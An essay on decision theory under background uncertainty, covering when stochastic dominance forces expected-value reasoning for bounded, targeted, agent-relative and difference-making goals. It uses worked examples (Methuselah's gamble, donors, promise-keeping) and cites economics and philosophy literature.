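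If background uncertainty follows a bell curve, the exponential function has a finite expectation however wide the curve is, so an agent with c = 500 refuses Methuselah's gamble. For any bell curve, then, some increasing utility function has a finite expectation and still ranks the sure thing above the gamble, which is why thin tails cannot produce full dominance.

Adding a floor removes this protection when the background has large tails. Suppose the agent with c at 500 treats every total below some terrible level as equally bad. Her expected utility is then finite under the Laplace background with a scale of 10,000 years, so she must prefer the gamble, however low the floor is.

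### What the bound covers

People usually adopt bounded utility functions so that tiny chances of enormous payoffs don't determine their choices. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more happy year. A devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working, then for one that is good for a hundred years with a slightly lower chance, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

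"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" shows that any theory must either recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of an enormous gain, sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive. The paper calls theories that refuse such gains "timid". An expected utility theory is timid exactly when its utility function has an upper bound.

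An agent's utility may be bounded because value itself is bounded, so that after enough happy years, more of them add almost nothing. Or value may be unbounded, but the agent is so averse to risk that its utility is bounded anyway. The difference matters to ethics but not to the argument about background uncertainty, because utility increases with the total in both cases.

Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound on value especially hard to believe, because additional years of misery do not seem to become less bad. But an agent who agrees with them and accepts only an upper bound may have no finite expected utilities to compare, as with the exponential function.

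It also matters whose good the bound covers. If it covers the whole universe, how close the agent is to the bound depends on what has happened in remote galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious drawback of timid theories. One could reply that the bound applies only to what is nearby, because some goods cannot occur far away or count for less there. They answer that some goods, such as the best kinds of lives, can occur anywhere and should not count for less because of distance. They add that it can seem just as strange for a choice to depend heavily on nearby value that the choice doesn't affect.

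*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, makes the same distinction when asking how much of the best possible future humanity is likely to achieve. It argues that if the bound covers the value of the whole universe, the view is approximately linear in practice, because the universe contains so much value that humanity can change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. If the bound covers only the difference humanity makes, the view may still be nearly linear when the bound is extremely high, but a future civilisation might come close to a bound low enough to match most people's intuitions.

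The argument for linearity doesn't require uncertainty. Suppose Methuselah has the arctangent utility function and knows that he already has 20,000 happy years. The gamble then raises his expected utility by about 40% more than the sure thing does, close to its 50% advantage in expected value. But the argument needs a utility function that bends more gently as the total grows. The slope of the exponential function instead falls by the same proportion with each additional year, so an agent with c = 500 refuses the gamble at any known total. We can conclude that a bounded view is nearly linear only if the payoffs are small compared with the distance over which the utility function bends, not just compared with the universe.

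An individual still faces background uncertainty if the bound on her goal applies only to humanity's effect on the universe. A donor with this goal cares about all the lives people have already lived and about what billions of others will do. She would avoid this uncertainty only if the bound applied to her own effect, which is a different kind of goal.

### Targets

Suppose an agent wants the total T to reach K and treats anything above K as no better than K itself. Its payoff is the smaller of T and K. For any level x up to K, the payoff is as likely to reach x as T is. Above K, the chance is zero for every option. So if one option dominates another before the cap is applied, it is still at least as likely to reach every level afterward.

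However, the dominance may become weak, meaning that the two options can tie. If the agent is certain that the background exceeds K by more than any option could lose, every option reaches the target and the agent is indifferent between them. For example, someone who wants at least a million people to have happy lives at some point in history can be practically sure that this has already happened.

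Any remaining doubt breaks the tie. Suppose Methuselah wants only to avoid a total more than 100,000 years below the centre of his Laplace background, whose scale is 10,000 years. His chance of failing is about 0.00225% with the sure thing and 0.00224% with the gamble. The gap is about nine in a hundred million, but the target gives him no other reason to choose between them, so he should take the gamble. The same holds for any other target, since the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total.

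A goal can also have a lower bound. Mu and colleagues consider people with limited liability, whose wealth cannot fall below a certain point because someone else bears any further loss. All outcomes below that point are equally bad for them, so no assumption about the tails of the background is needed, and a wide enough bell curve is sufficient.

Methuselah's case shows how wide the background uncertainty must be. Suppose every total more than 100,000 years below the mean is equally bad for him. By their formula, the gamble dominates the sure thing when his background is a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 12,700 years or more. Without this floor, no standard deviation would be large enough. A limit on what an agent cares about can therefore make dominance easier to achieve, because the agent no longer cares about differences among very low totals, where a bell curve would otherwise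 prevent dominance.

### When the background itself has a lowest value

A lower bound on the background has the opposite effect from limited liability, although both can be described as putting a floor under the agent's total. If the background cannot fall below some value, a sure benefit raises the worst possible total. Under limited liability, the background may lie far below the floor, so a small sure benefit guarantees no improvement.

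The following proof covers every such case. Let L be the lowest value of the background, and suppose it has some chance of being within any given distance of L. Let a and b be the worst simple payoffs of options A and B, with a less than b.

1. If the agent chooses B, the total is certain to be at least L + b.
2. If the agent chooses A, there is some chance that the simple payoff is a, and, independently, some chance that the background is below L + (b − a).
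3. If both happen, the total is below L + b. So A is less likely than B to reach L + b, and A does not dominate B.

The proof does not depend on the width of the background. Whether an agent's background ranges from −10 to 10 or from minus a trillion to a trillion, an option with a worse worst case can never dominate.

The failure may still be confined to a small part of the range. Suppose Methuselah's background is equally likely to be anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000 years. The sure thing guarantees him a total of at least −9,900, while the gamble has a 0.45% chance of falling short of that. The sure thing is more likely to reach any level between −10,000 and −9,000, but above that the gamble is more likely to reach every attainable level. He can justify taking the sure thing only if he cares a great deal about the bottom 1,000 years of a 20,000-year range.

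Making the range ten times wider leaves this region at 1,000 years and reduces the gamble's largest disadvantage to 0.045%. Dominance strictly fails at any width, but an agent whose utility function doesn't put enormous weight on the worst possible totals will behave much as it would with an unbounded background.

Tarsney is inclined to think that even an agent with narrow concerns should have an unbounded background, since one should give a probability of zero only to what is impossible a priori and perhaps to what observation has directly contradicted. He acknowledges that this is controversial. The argument also does not apply to goals whose limits are set by definition, such as a high score on an exam marked from 0 to 100.

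Suppose a student cares only about her total mark. She has handed in one paper, worth up to 60 marks, and considers every mark from 0 to 60 equally likely. For the remaining 40 marks, she can answer an easy question and be sure of 20, or try a hard question that gives her 40 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The hard question is worth 24 marks on average, but it does not dominate the easy one, because the easy one guarantees a total of at least 20.

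If she only needs to pass, her choice depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 50, the easy question gives her a 50% chance of passing and the hard question about 57%. With a pass mark of 30, the easy question gives her about 83% and the hard question 80%. Her uncertainty about the first paper matters to her decision, but it doesn't make one option better for every purpose.

### Pass-or-fail tasks and partial success

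Some tasks have only two outcomes. A plumber who cares only that a tap stops dripping may have one method that works 90% of the time and another that works 80% of the time. The first dominates because it is more likely to succeed. Since there is no middle outcome to trade against a better one, the plumber should choose the method with the highest probability of success, whatever their attitude to risk.

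An agent with a pass-or-fail goal, including an AI system that cares only whether it completes its assigned task, behaves as though it were maximising expected value, even if it knows everything else about the world. Background uncertainty doesn't change this. Pomatto and colleagues note that if one option dominates another, it still does so after the same independent uncertainty is added to both.

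This changes as soon as a third outcome is possible. Suppose the plumber can either tighten a fitting, which is certain to reduce the drip but won't stop it, or replace a valve, which will stop the drip with probability 0.6 and otherwise leave it unchanged. Neither option dominates, because tightening the fitting is more likely to achieve at least partial success, but only replacing the valve can achieve full success.

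Expected value can rank the two options only if partial success has a numerical value. If partial success is worth half as much as full success, the valve has the higher expected value, 0.6 to 0.5. If it is worth 70% as much, the fitting does. Dominance uses only the order of the outcomes, which does not determine this value. Even if everyone agreed on the value, a cautious plumber could still choose the fitting.

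Background uncertainty could remove this freedom, as it did for Methuselah, but the plumber has no such uncertainty. He would have some if he cared about the combined result of this job and many others whose outcomes he doesn't know. But each job has a worst possible outcome, so any fixed number of jobs has a lowest possible total. By the proof above, replacing the valve still would not dominate tightening the fitting, because its worst case is worse.

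## Goals limited to oneself or one's group

Most people want their own lives, their families or their countries to do well. Philosophers call such goals agent-relative because they refer to the agent who has them. If you and your neighbour each want your own life to go well, you have different goals. Most people do not aim at the total good of the world, which is an agent-neutral goal because it counts value the same wherever it occurs and whoever brings it about.

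An agent-relative goal can still be a sum with an unknown part. A man who cares only about the number of happy days in his life gets a few of them from any one choice and an unknown number from everything else that happens to him. His background includes his future illnesses, his friendships and the date of his death, but not distant galaxies.

Tarsney calls agents "parochial" if they care only about what happens inside some boundary. The boundary may enclose one person, a village, a nation, the present generation or all life that began on Earth. His argument from the size of the universe does not apply to an agent who cares only about a village, but he thinks his arguments from similar hypotheses and from averaging candidate distributions still support large tails in that agent's background uncertainty.

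Tarsney accepts that a villager's background uncertainty is narrower than that of someone who values all welfare everywhere. But only its width relative to the stakes matters, and most choices put very little at stake. He finds that even his uncertainty about his own lifetime welfare is large compared with what an ordinary choice can add to it.

### Small and large stakes for the same person

Methuselah's gamble became dominant once the scale of his background was about 16 times the sure payoff. The same ratio applies to any gamble that offers a 10% chance of 15 times the sure payoff. For a 10% chance of 15 good days to dominate one good day for certain, your background needs a scale of only about 16 days. The 25th and 75th percentiles of that background are 22 days apart, and a broken leg could easily make that much difference to a life.

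Suppose Nora cares only about the number of happy years in her life, with bad years counting against good ones. Her background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution whose 25th and 75th percentiles are 10 years apart, so its scale is about 7.2 years. This is more than 160 times the scale required in the choice about the good day. Nora must therefore take the gamble, however cautious she is about her life as a whole.

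Nora's background uncertainty stops being wide enough for dominance when the sure payoff exceeds about 167 days. Suppose a doctor offers her one extra happy year for certain or a 10% chance of 15 extra happy years. Her chance of ending up below her central estimate is 43.5% with the sure year and 45.6% with the gamble. Her chance of ending up at least 10 years above it is 14.4% with the sure year and 18.8% with the gamble. Neither option dominates, so Nora may take the sure year.

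Large decisions also tend to leave less background uncertainty. If Nora moves to another country, she changes her job, her friends and perhaps her health, so the simple payoff includes most of what was uncertain about her future. Independence also becomes harder to defend, because she can only enjoy a good year at 85 if she is alive then, and how long she lives also affects the rest of her total.

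Tarsney's argument from later choices also applies to one person. About 25 more gambles, each with a 10% chance of 15 good days, would together have the same standard deviation as the background uncertainty needed for the first gamble. But if Nora always chooses the sure day instead, her later choices add nothing to her uncertainty.

The larger the group an agent cares about, the higher the stakes at which the background becomes too narrow. The following table shows this for a Laplace background and a gamble with a 10% chance of 15 times the sure benefit. The villagers and citizens have an average of 40 years left to live. The agent's percentiles for the average quality of those years are a tenth of a happy year apart for the village and a hundredth of a happy year apart for the nation.

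| Whose welfare counts | Distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles (happy years) | Largest sure benefit at which the gamble dominates (happy years) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 0.46 |
| A village of 500 | 2,000 | 91 |
| A nation of 60 million | 24 million | 1.1 million |

A villager deciding how to help a neighbour must take the gamble with the higher expected value. A village doctor may have to choose between saving five people for certain and a 10% chance of saving 75. Five lives of 40 happy years each add up to 200 happy years, which is enough at stake that the doctor may save the five. Someone who cares about the whole nation may choose the safer option only when at least about 27,000 lives are at stake. Few private citizens make a choice that large, but a health minister might during an epidemic.

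### Whether a life has a worst possible total

These results use a Laplace background, which has no lowest value. A single life seems to have one, because nobody on record has lived much beyond 120 and this seems to limit how much misery a life can contain. If there is such a limit, the sure day raises Nora's worst possible total and the gamble does not, so by the proof in the previous section the gamble cannot dominate.

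A limit on how good a life can be doesn't cause this problem, because, as Mu and colleagues point out, a favourable gamble can dominate even when the background is bounded above. However, a ceiling gives more freedom to people who like risk. Suppose Nora's background has no floor but cannot exceed 100 happy years. Buying a bad lottery ticket gives her some chance of more than 100, and refusing it gives her none, so refusing doesn't dominate buying. For dominance to track expected value in every choice between two gambles, Mu and colleagues require the background to have large tails on both sides.

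Tarsney replies that only a priori impossibilities, and perhaps propositions contradicted by observation, deserve probability zero. This has some force in Nora's case. A miserable life of a thousand years is logically possible, and other people's deaths at younger ages do not directly contradict it. Anyone who takes radical life extension or an afterlife seriously already gives such a life some probability.

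But a probability above zero is not enough, because a bell curve gives some probability to every range of totals and its tails are still too thin. Tarsney therefore also needs his arguments for large tails, and the one about similar hypotheses is weaker for a life than for the universe. Nora has good evidence that she is far more likely to reach 110 than 115, because death rates rise steeply with age. She lacks such evidence only for totals far beyond any normal life, such as 1,000 versus 1,001 years of misery.

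Averaging the candidate distributions helps more. Suppose Nora's background is a bell curve with the same percentiles as before, except that she gives a one-in-a-million probability to a Laplace distribution with the same centre and a scale of 70 years. The tails are now large, but the density is steep before the Laplace part takes over. About 38 years below the centre, it nearly doubles with each year towards the centre. The condition that Mu and colleagues prove still guarantees that the gamble dominates if the sure payoff is at most about 35 days, compared with 167 days for a pure Laplace background. So a tiny doubt about the limits of human life is enough for choices about good days, but may not be enough for choices about good seasons.

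Even if Nora rejects Tarsney's reply, she has little reason to refuse the gamble on 15 good days. Suppose her Laplace background stops 40 years below its centre. The sure day is then more likely than the gamble to reach levels within 10 days of the worst possible life, but by less than one in a million. The gamble is more likely to reach each higher level. To justify taking the sure day, she would have to value an extra day within those lowest 10 days about 150,000 times as much as she does, on average, elsewhere. That would not violate any dominance rule, but it would be a very strange way to value a life.

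### Small bets and uncertain wealth

Wealth is the easiest agent-relative goal to measure. Tarsney points out that if someone cares only about her lifetime income, her simple and background payoffs must be added up in money, such as dollars or euros. With enough background uncertainty, she must therefore rank her options roughly by expected income, even if she is very cautious about her total income.

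Many people instead refuse an even chance of winning 11 dollars or losing 10, a pattern economists call small-stakes risk aversion. Expected utility theory has trouble explaining this. Rabin showed in 2000 that, under the theory, a risk-averse person who refuses an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100 whenever her wealth is below 300,000 dollars must also refuse an even chance of winning 12 million dollars or losing 2,000 at any wealth below 290,000. Many economists turned to loss aversion, the idea that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

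Mu and colleagues show that loss aversion is not enough by itself. They prove that, with plausible background risk, no theory of choice can combine three claims:

1. People are averse to risk in small gambles.
2. Their preferences respect stochastic dominance.
3. They take background risk into account.

Their proof uses an imaginary agent. Let G(a) be the probability that the person's background wealth is at most a. Accepting a bet X is dominant if, at every level a, it does not raise the chance of ending at or below a:

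E[G(a − X)] ≤ G(a).

The inequality holds at every level exactly when a hypothetical agent with no background risk and utility function u(a) = −G(−a) would accept the bet at every level of wealth. This agent's risk aversion at wealth a equals the proportional steepness of the background density at −a. If the density is gentle, the agent is therefore never very risk-averse and accepts any favourable bet that is small enough. The method gives a tight condition, meaning that if the density is steeper anywhere than the limit for a given level of riskiness, some favourable bet with that riskiness is not dominant.

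The assumptions are modest. The bet must be independent of the rest of the person's wealth. The density of that other wealth must be positive everywhere and eventually decreasing, and its left tail must be large unless the person has limited liability. The person must prefer more money to less and care only about the distribution of final wealth.

The table gives the standard deviation of background wealth that is sufficient for each even-chance bet. The logistic distribution resembles a bell curve but has exponential tails. The last column assumes average wealth of 100,000 dollars and limited liability at zero.

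| Win / lose (dollars) | Laplace | Logistic | Bell curve with limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 10 | 156 | 200 | 3,318 |
| 110 / 100 | 1,557 | 1,997 | 10,498 |
| 550 / 500 | 7,784 | 9,983 | 23,525 |
| 1,100 / 1,000 | 15,568 | 19,967 | 33,361 |

Mu and colleagues compare these figures with the uncertainty in the wealth of an investor who has $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund. The standard deviation of her wealth is about $1,000 at the end of the day and $15,000 at the end of the year. If the tails are exponential, one day's uncertainty is enough for the smallest bet in the table. A year's is enough for the bet of 550 against 500 but falls just short for the bet of 1,100 against 1,000.

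Real investors refuse bets well within this range. Mu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Barberis, Huang and Thaler of clients of an American bank, whose median wealth was above 10 million dollars. When asked about the bet of 550 against 500 as a hypothetical, 71% refused. With 10 million dollars in the same fund, one day's standard deviation would be about 100,000 dollars, ten times the logistic figure in the table. With a bell curve and limited liability, such a client would need a standard deviation of about 235,000 dollars, still far less than a year's uncertainty.

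Loss aversion also has less effect when there is background risk. Mu and colleagues applied cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose, using standard estimates in which losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. They found that a person with these preferences accepts the bet to win 11 dollars or lose 10 once the standard deviation of her wealth reaches 62 dollars, whether the background is Laplace, logistic or a bell curve. The bet alone would decide whether she gains or loses, but it rarely does so when added to a much larger uncertain amount, so the extra weight on losses has little effect on her choice.

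The floor is also a problem for wealth. An investor without debts cannot lose more than she has in the fund. If she still has to pay a lost bet when the fund is worthless, refusing the bet gives her a better worst case, so accepting it cannot strictly dominate. If nobody can collect the 10 dollars, her liability is limited and the result holds.

### People who judge each gamble in isolation

Small-stakes risk aversion is common, and few economists want to give up stochastic dominance. Mu and colleagues conclude that any explanation must include narrow framing, which means judging a gamble separately from other, independent risks. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, tested this habit directly by repeating a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. They gave participants two decisions on one sheet, with instructions to look at both before choosing, and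 said that they would add the results together for the final payment:

- Decision 1: (A) a sure gain of £2.40, or (B) a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- Decision 2: (C) a sure loss of £7.50, or (D) a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people like a sure gain but will gamble to avoid a sure loss, so they choose A and D. The combined results show the mistake:

| Combination | With probability 25% | With probability 75% |
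|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

B and C together are exactly as risky as A and D and pay 10 pence more in every case. Nobody who cares about the total payment has a reason to prefer A and D, whatever their attitude to risk.

Even so, Rabin and Weizsäcker report that 28% of participants chose A and D for real money, compared with 60% in the original experiment. When the stakes were a hundred times larger but hypothetical, about 60% of their participants chose this dominated pair, including 66% in a representative survey of the American public. They estimate from a statistical model that people make about 89% of such decisions in isolation. The model assumes that everyone has the same utility function, so this figure is only a rough guide.

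People with other patterns of preferences make the same mistake. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that almost anyone who judges gambles in isolation will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent decisions. For most people, the amount they would give up to avoid a gamble changes when every prize in it rises or falls by the same sum. One can therefore set the prices so that they pay a high price to avoid a gamble in one range of prizes and refuse to pay a lower price to avoid the same gamble in another range. The opposite choices would leave them with the same risk and more money. People with an exponential utility function are an exception, because the amount they would pay does not change.

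One could object that these people may care about how each bet turns out rather than about their total wealth. In that case they would have no background uncertainty, like the plumber who cares only about one tap, and choosing A and D would not be a mistake.

Rabin and Weizsäcker's results count against this, at least in their experiment. When they offered the four combinations as a single choice, nobody in the laboratory chose A and D, and the share choosing them in the survey fell from 66% to 6%. Most participants had apparently wanted the larger total but failed to add up the payoffs. In another example, though, 29% still chose a dominated combination after seeing the totals, which the experimenters say they cannot explain.

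## Goals about one's own effect or one's own conduct

The participants in that experiment mostly ignored part of the total by mistake. Other people ignore the rest of the world on purpose, because their goal concerns only their own effect or conduct. A donor who says she wants to "make a difference" may have such a goal, and so may someone who aims to keep his promises.

### How the background cancels

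A difference-making goal scores an option by how much better the world is than if the agent had done nothing. If V(A) is the value of the world when the agent chooses option A, and V(nothing) is its value when she does nothing, the payoff of A is

V(A) − V(nothing).

When value is additive, V(A) is the simple payoff plus the background payoff, and V(nothing) is the same background payoff alone. Subtracting V(nothing) from V(A) therefore leaves only the simple payoff, whatever the background's size, dispersion or tails. This holds even when the expected total is undefined, because saving a child adds one life whatever the rest of the universe contains.

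Tarsney describes a utilitarian, Alice, who faces Methuselah's choice on behalf of other people, with the same payoffs and the same Laplace background with a scale of 10,000 years. Alice wants the world to be better. Suppose that Ben has the same options and beliefs, and cares about happiness in all the same places, but wants to have made the world better himself.

The sure option gives Alice a 50% chance that the world's total ends up at least 100 years above her central estimate, and the gamble gives her a 50.2% chance. The gamble dominates, as it did for Methuselah, so she must take it. For Ben, the sure option is certain to add 100 years, but only the gamble can add 1,500, so neither option dominates and he may take the sure one.

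Ben's freedom from background uncertainty matters only if he is risk-averse. If he ranked options by the expected difference he makes, he would take the gamble, as Alice does, because subtracting V(nothing) lowers the expected value of every option by the same amount. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) therefore directs its criticism at people who are risk-averse about the difference they make.

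### Credit for a rescue

"Making a difference" can also mean being the direct cause of something good. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jacinta and Abdullah passing a pond where a child is drowning and only one of them can attempt a rescue. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. She directly saves a life, but by the formula above, she has added nothing if Abdullah would have succeeded, and she has made things worse if he would have been more likely to succeed.

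The formula is a better guide than Jacinta's motive, but following it can lead to strange wishes. Jon can help after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, he will save 6 people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save 2 and 1 will still die. If Jon always prefers to make a bigger difference, he will hope for the severe disaster. Greaves and colleagues compare him to a patient who hopes for an illness that will make him lose 14 years of life rather than 1, because treatment would restore 6 years instead of 2.

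They grant that this wish cannot lead Jon to do anything bad. If he could choose how severe the landslide was, the extra deaths would count against the difference he made.

### Choosing the worse world

When an agent is uncertain, caution about the difference it makes can affect its choices. Greaves and colleagues show this with a fair coin. The table shows the value of the world, and x is a small positive amount.

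| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

A and B each give a 50% chance of 10. For the other 50%, A gives 20 and B gives slightly more, so B dominates A for anyone who cares how good the world is. But A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of the difference she makes. With x at 5, A has a utility of 3.16 and B an expected utility of 2.5, so she chooses A. She does so for any x below 20. (A note in the paper gives the limit as 2.5, which does not fit the table.)

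The coin here decides both how good the world already is and how well B turns out, so the part of the world that the agent does not affect is not independent of her simple payoff. The problem also arises without this link, as in Ben's case. His background is independent of his choice, but the 100 years he prefers are still dominated in terms of the world's value, unless the background has a lowest value.

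Ben does respect dominance with respect to the difference he makes. Mu and colleagues showed that three claims are incompatible, and Ben's goal gives him a reason to drop the one about background risk. People who merely judge gambles in isolation drop it by mistake.

Greaves and colleagues think that many donors resemble Ben. Their example, Mustafa, has $1,000 to give and believes that each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money cuts his chance of achieving nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%. Suppose that if the charities work, $1,000 would produce 22 happy years at the better one and 20 at the other. If his utility is the square root of the difference he makes, splitting has an expected utility of 2.77 and giving everything to the better charity has 2.35, so he splits. If he instead cared about the total and had a Laplace background with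 a scale above about 121 years, then by Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem, giving everything to the better charity would dominate.

Their other donor, Evie, can spend $1,000 on preventing human extinction, with perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance that her money is decisive, or on a health programme that will probably do a modest amount of good. Background uncertainty leaves her more freedom to refuse the long shot. Even if the health programme saved a life for certain, and even with a dispersion of 10¹⁹ lives, the long shot would dominate only if its probability were above about one in 10¹⁹, and her chance is 100,000 times smaller. But she still needs a reason that concerns the total, and wanting to avoid wasting her own money is not one. Caution about the total could even favour preventing extinction.

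### Cautious agents in a group

Agents who are cautious about the difference they each make can also do worse as a group. Greaves and colleagues give the example of Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves 2 lives but does harm equivalent to, say, half a life. The risky project saves either 0 lives or 4, with equal probability. If both men choose the risky project, exactly one of them succeeds. The table shows the total number of lives saved, less the harm.

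| | Rio plays safe | Rio takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Renzo plays safe** | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| **Renzo takes the risk** | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

If each man's utility is the square root of the difference he himself makes, the safe project is worth 1.22 to him and the risky one 1, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose the safe project and together achieve 3, although they would have achieved 4 for certain if both had chosen the risky one.

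Rio and Renzo have done worse by their shared measure of the good, but not by their own preferences. As Greaves and colleagues note, if both had taken the risk, one of them would have saved nobody and would have wished that they had played safe. Both sides in a prisoner's dilemma would gladly sign a binding agreement to cooperate, but Rio and Renzo would refuse one, because each prefers saving 1.5 lives himself for certain to an even chance of saving 0 or 4.

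Large groups are almost as certain to do worse by choosing the sure option when the gambles are independent. A thousand donors like Ben, each choosing it, add 100,000 happy years. If they all took the gamble, they would expect to add 150,000 and would have a more than 99.9% chance of adding over 100,000.

One objection is that people who want the world to be better can also end up with a bad result if they misjudge what the others will do or disagree about the facts. Greaves and colleagues reply that these failures come from beliefs or poor communication, whereas Rio and Renzo's failure comes from neither. Greaves and colleagues also prove that agents with the same beliefs and the same utility function over the total always have a good solution available, because nobody gains by abandoning the combination of choices with the highest expected utility.

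Differences in caution are harder to explain away. In a further example of theirs, with small amounts filled in here, a coin decides the smaller or larger number of lives in each pair:

| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Hong chooses A** | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
| **Hong chooses B** | 98 | 49 or 149 |

Both women care about the total number of lives saved, but Hong is cautious and Liu is risk-neutral. Each prefers B whatever the other does, so both choose B and, however the coin lands, save one life fewer in total than if both had chosen A.

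Background uncertainty solves this problem. If Hong's background, the number of lives going well elsewhere, has a Laplace distribution with a scale above about 2,500 lives, A dominates B for her whatever Liu does. She then chooses A and Liu chooses B, which saves 101 lives on average, more than any other combination. Rio and Renzo cannot benefit in this way because their goals leave them no background.

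### Reasons to care about one's own difference

The most personal defence of caring about one's own effect is that making a difference gives meaning to a life. Someone who gives up comforts to pay for bed nets and saves hundreds of children has done something significant, but someone who makes the same sacrifice to try to prevent extinction will almost certainly change nothing and may feel that the sacrifice was pointless.

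Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains the preference, but reply that most such people hope to find meaning by being benevolent, and it seems incoherent to pursue that through choices that conflict with benevolence. This reply does not apply to a donor who admits he wants his own life to matter and does not claim to be purely benevolent. Greaves and colleagues do not say that every such wish is morally wrong.

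Another defence, a practical one, is that a donor can estimate what her money will add but has no idea how much happiness the universe contains, so she should attend to what she can estimate. This shortcut works for a risk-neutral donor, who ranks her options the same way whether she considers her own effect or the total. It does not justify caution, because Alice's ignorance about the universe is the reason the gamble dominates for her.

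### What counts as doing nothing

The formula also needs a baseline, and it is not obvious why that should be doing nothing. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to something like difference-making risk aversion but finds the usual version biased towards inaction. Suppose that acting and doing nothing each have a 50% chance of causing a tornado through a long chain of tiny effects, and that acting would cause it in exactly the circumstances where doing nothing would not. The world is worth 0 with the tornado and 1 without it. Both options give the same chances, but acting makes a difference of either +1 or −1, so an agent who is averse to difference-making risk does nothing. Almost any act could have such side effects. If the baseline is instead the agent's current plan, such as a standing donation, the same risk aversion discourages her from changing it.

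Unpredictable side effects like the tornado also mean that the background cancels less completely than the formula suggests. If Ben chooses between two charities, each will have such side effects compared with doing nothing. They differ between the options, so they are not a background payoff. But dominance compares only probabilities, so they act like a background if they have the same distribution for both charities and are independent of the intended benefits. Ben would then have to take the gamble if that distribution was wide enough and had large tails. Nobody has a good estimate of its tails, and it excludes the past and everything else that Ben cannot influence. He could still remain free to refuse the gamble by counting only the effects he can foresee.

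One of several repairs St Jules considers is to weight both gains and losses less than proportionally, for example by applying the arctangent function to the difference. The tornado then no longer counts against acting, since +1 and −1 cancel out. But in the coin example, the agent would still choose A over B, however large x was.

Another repair is to compare the options by rank. The agent compares the worst outcomes of acting with the worst outcomes of doing nothing, the middling with the middling and the best with the best, rather than comparing what would have happened in the same circumstances. This rules out dominated options, but it lets background uncertainty affect the choice again. With Ben's numbers, the sure option adds 100 years at every rank, and the gamble adds between about 140 years at the bottom and 161 at the top, so Ben must take the gamble however cautious he is. St Jules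 notes that the agent could leave out unaffected beings before ranking the outcomes, but then her choices could again be dominated in terms of the world's value.

### Keeping promises and not killing

Many moral rules concern what an agent does herself. Greaves and colleagues quote the philosopher Liam Murphy on the rule against killing: "my aim is that I not kill, not that killings be minimized". Someone who wanted as few killings as possible, whoever committed them, would have every other killing in the world in their background, while someone with Murphy's aim would have none of them.

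If a goal concerns only the present act, there is no background payoff to add. A man who has promised to be home by six will either keep the promise or break it. He may not know whether the train will run, but that uncertainty is part of the simple payoff. Like the plumber with one tap, he should choose the route most likely to get him home on time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses how an absolute ban on killing should treat acts that carry only a tiny risk of death. If the agent's only aim is to minimize the chance that this act kills anyone, she must take the bus whenever it is even slightly safer for others than driving, however inconvenient.

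Extending the aim to her whole life need not change this. Suppose she wants never to have killed anyone. Her chance of success is the chance that this act kills nobody multiplied by the chance that none of her other acts kills anyone. If the acts are independent, the second chance is the same whichever option she chooses, so it cannot change the ranking. If she is sure that she has already killed someone, the goal no longer guides her.

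If an agent wants to commit as few violations as possible over her lifetime, her goal becomes an uncertain sum. Suppose Ruth has promised to visit eight friends today. She can cancel one visit and be sure of making the other seven, or take a route that gives her a 90% chance of making all eight visits and a 10% chance of making none. She breaks 0.8 promises on average if she takes the risky route and 1 if she cancels. If Ruth cares only about today's promises, neither option dominates, and she may cancel one visit.

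If she wants to break as few promises as possible in her life, she must also count those she has forgotten breaking and those she will break later. Suppose she expects about 20 of these other broken promises, and each possible number is about 95% as likely as the one before. Her chance of breaking at least 20 promises in all is 39.6% if she cancels and 39.5% if she takes the risky route. The risky route also gives a lower chance of reaching any other total, so it dominates cancelling. With this kind of distribution, she would need to expect at least 16 other broken promises for the risky route to dominate.

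A person can make only so many promises in a lifetime, so strict dominance fails at the very worst totals, as it did for Nora's happy years. Independence is also doubtful, because a person who takes risks with her friends' time today may well do so again.

Counting violations in this way gives an agent much less background uncertainty when people almost never break the rule. Suppose someone who wants to kill as few people as possible over her lifetime must choose between a 1% chance of killing three people and a 2% chance of killing one. She is almost certain that the rest of her count is zero. The first option makes her less likely to kill anyone and the second makes her less likely to kill three, and her background uncertainty is too narrow for either to dominate. A surgeon who suspects that his mistakes have killed an unknown number of patients has a wider background, and an agent who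 weighs such duties against the total good has a much wider one.

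## Mixed values and values that are not sums

Many people who care about the total good also want to keep their promises, look after their friends and finish their own projects. They give the total only some weight in their decisions, and they may not know how much.

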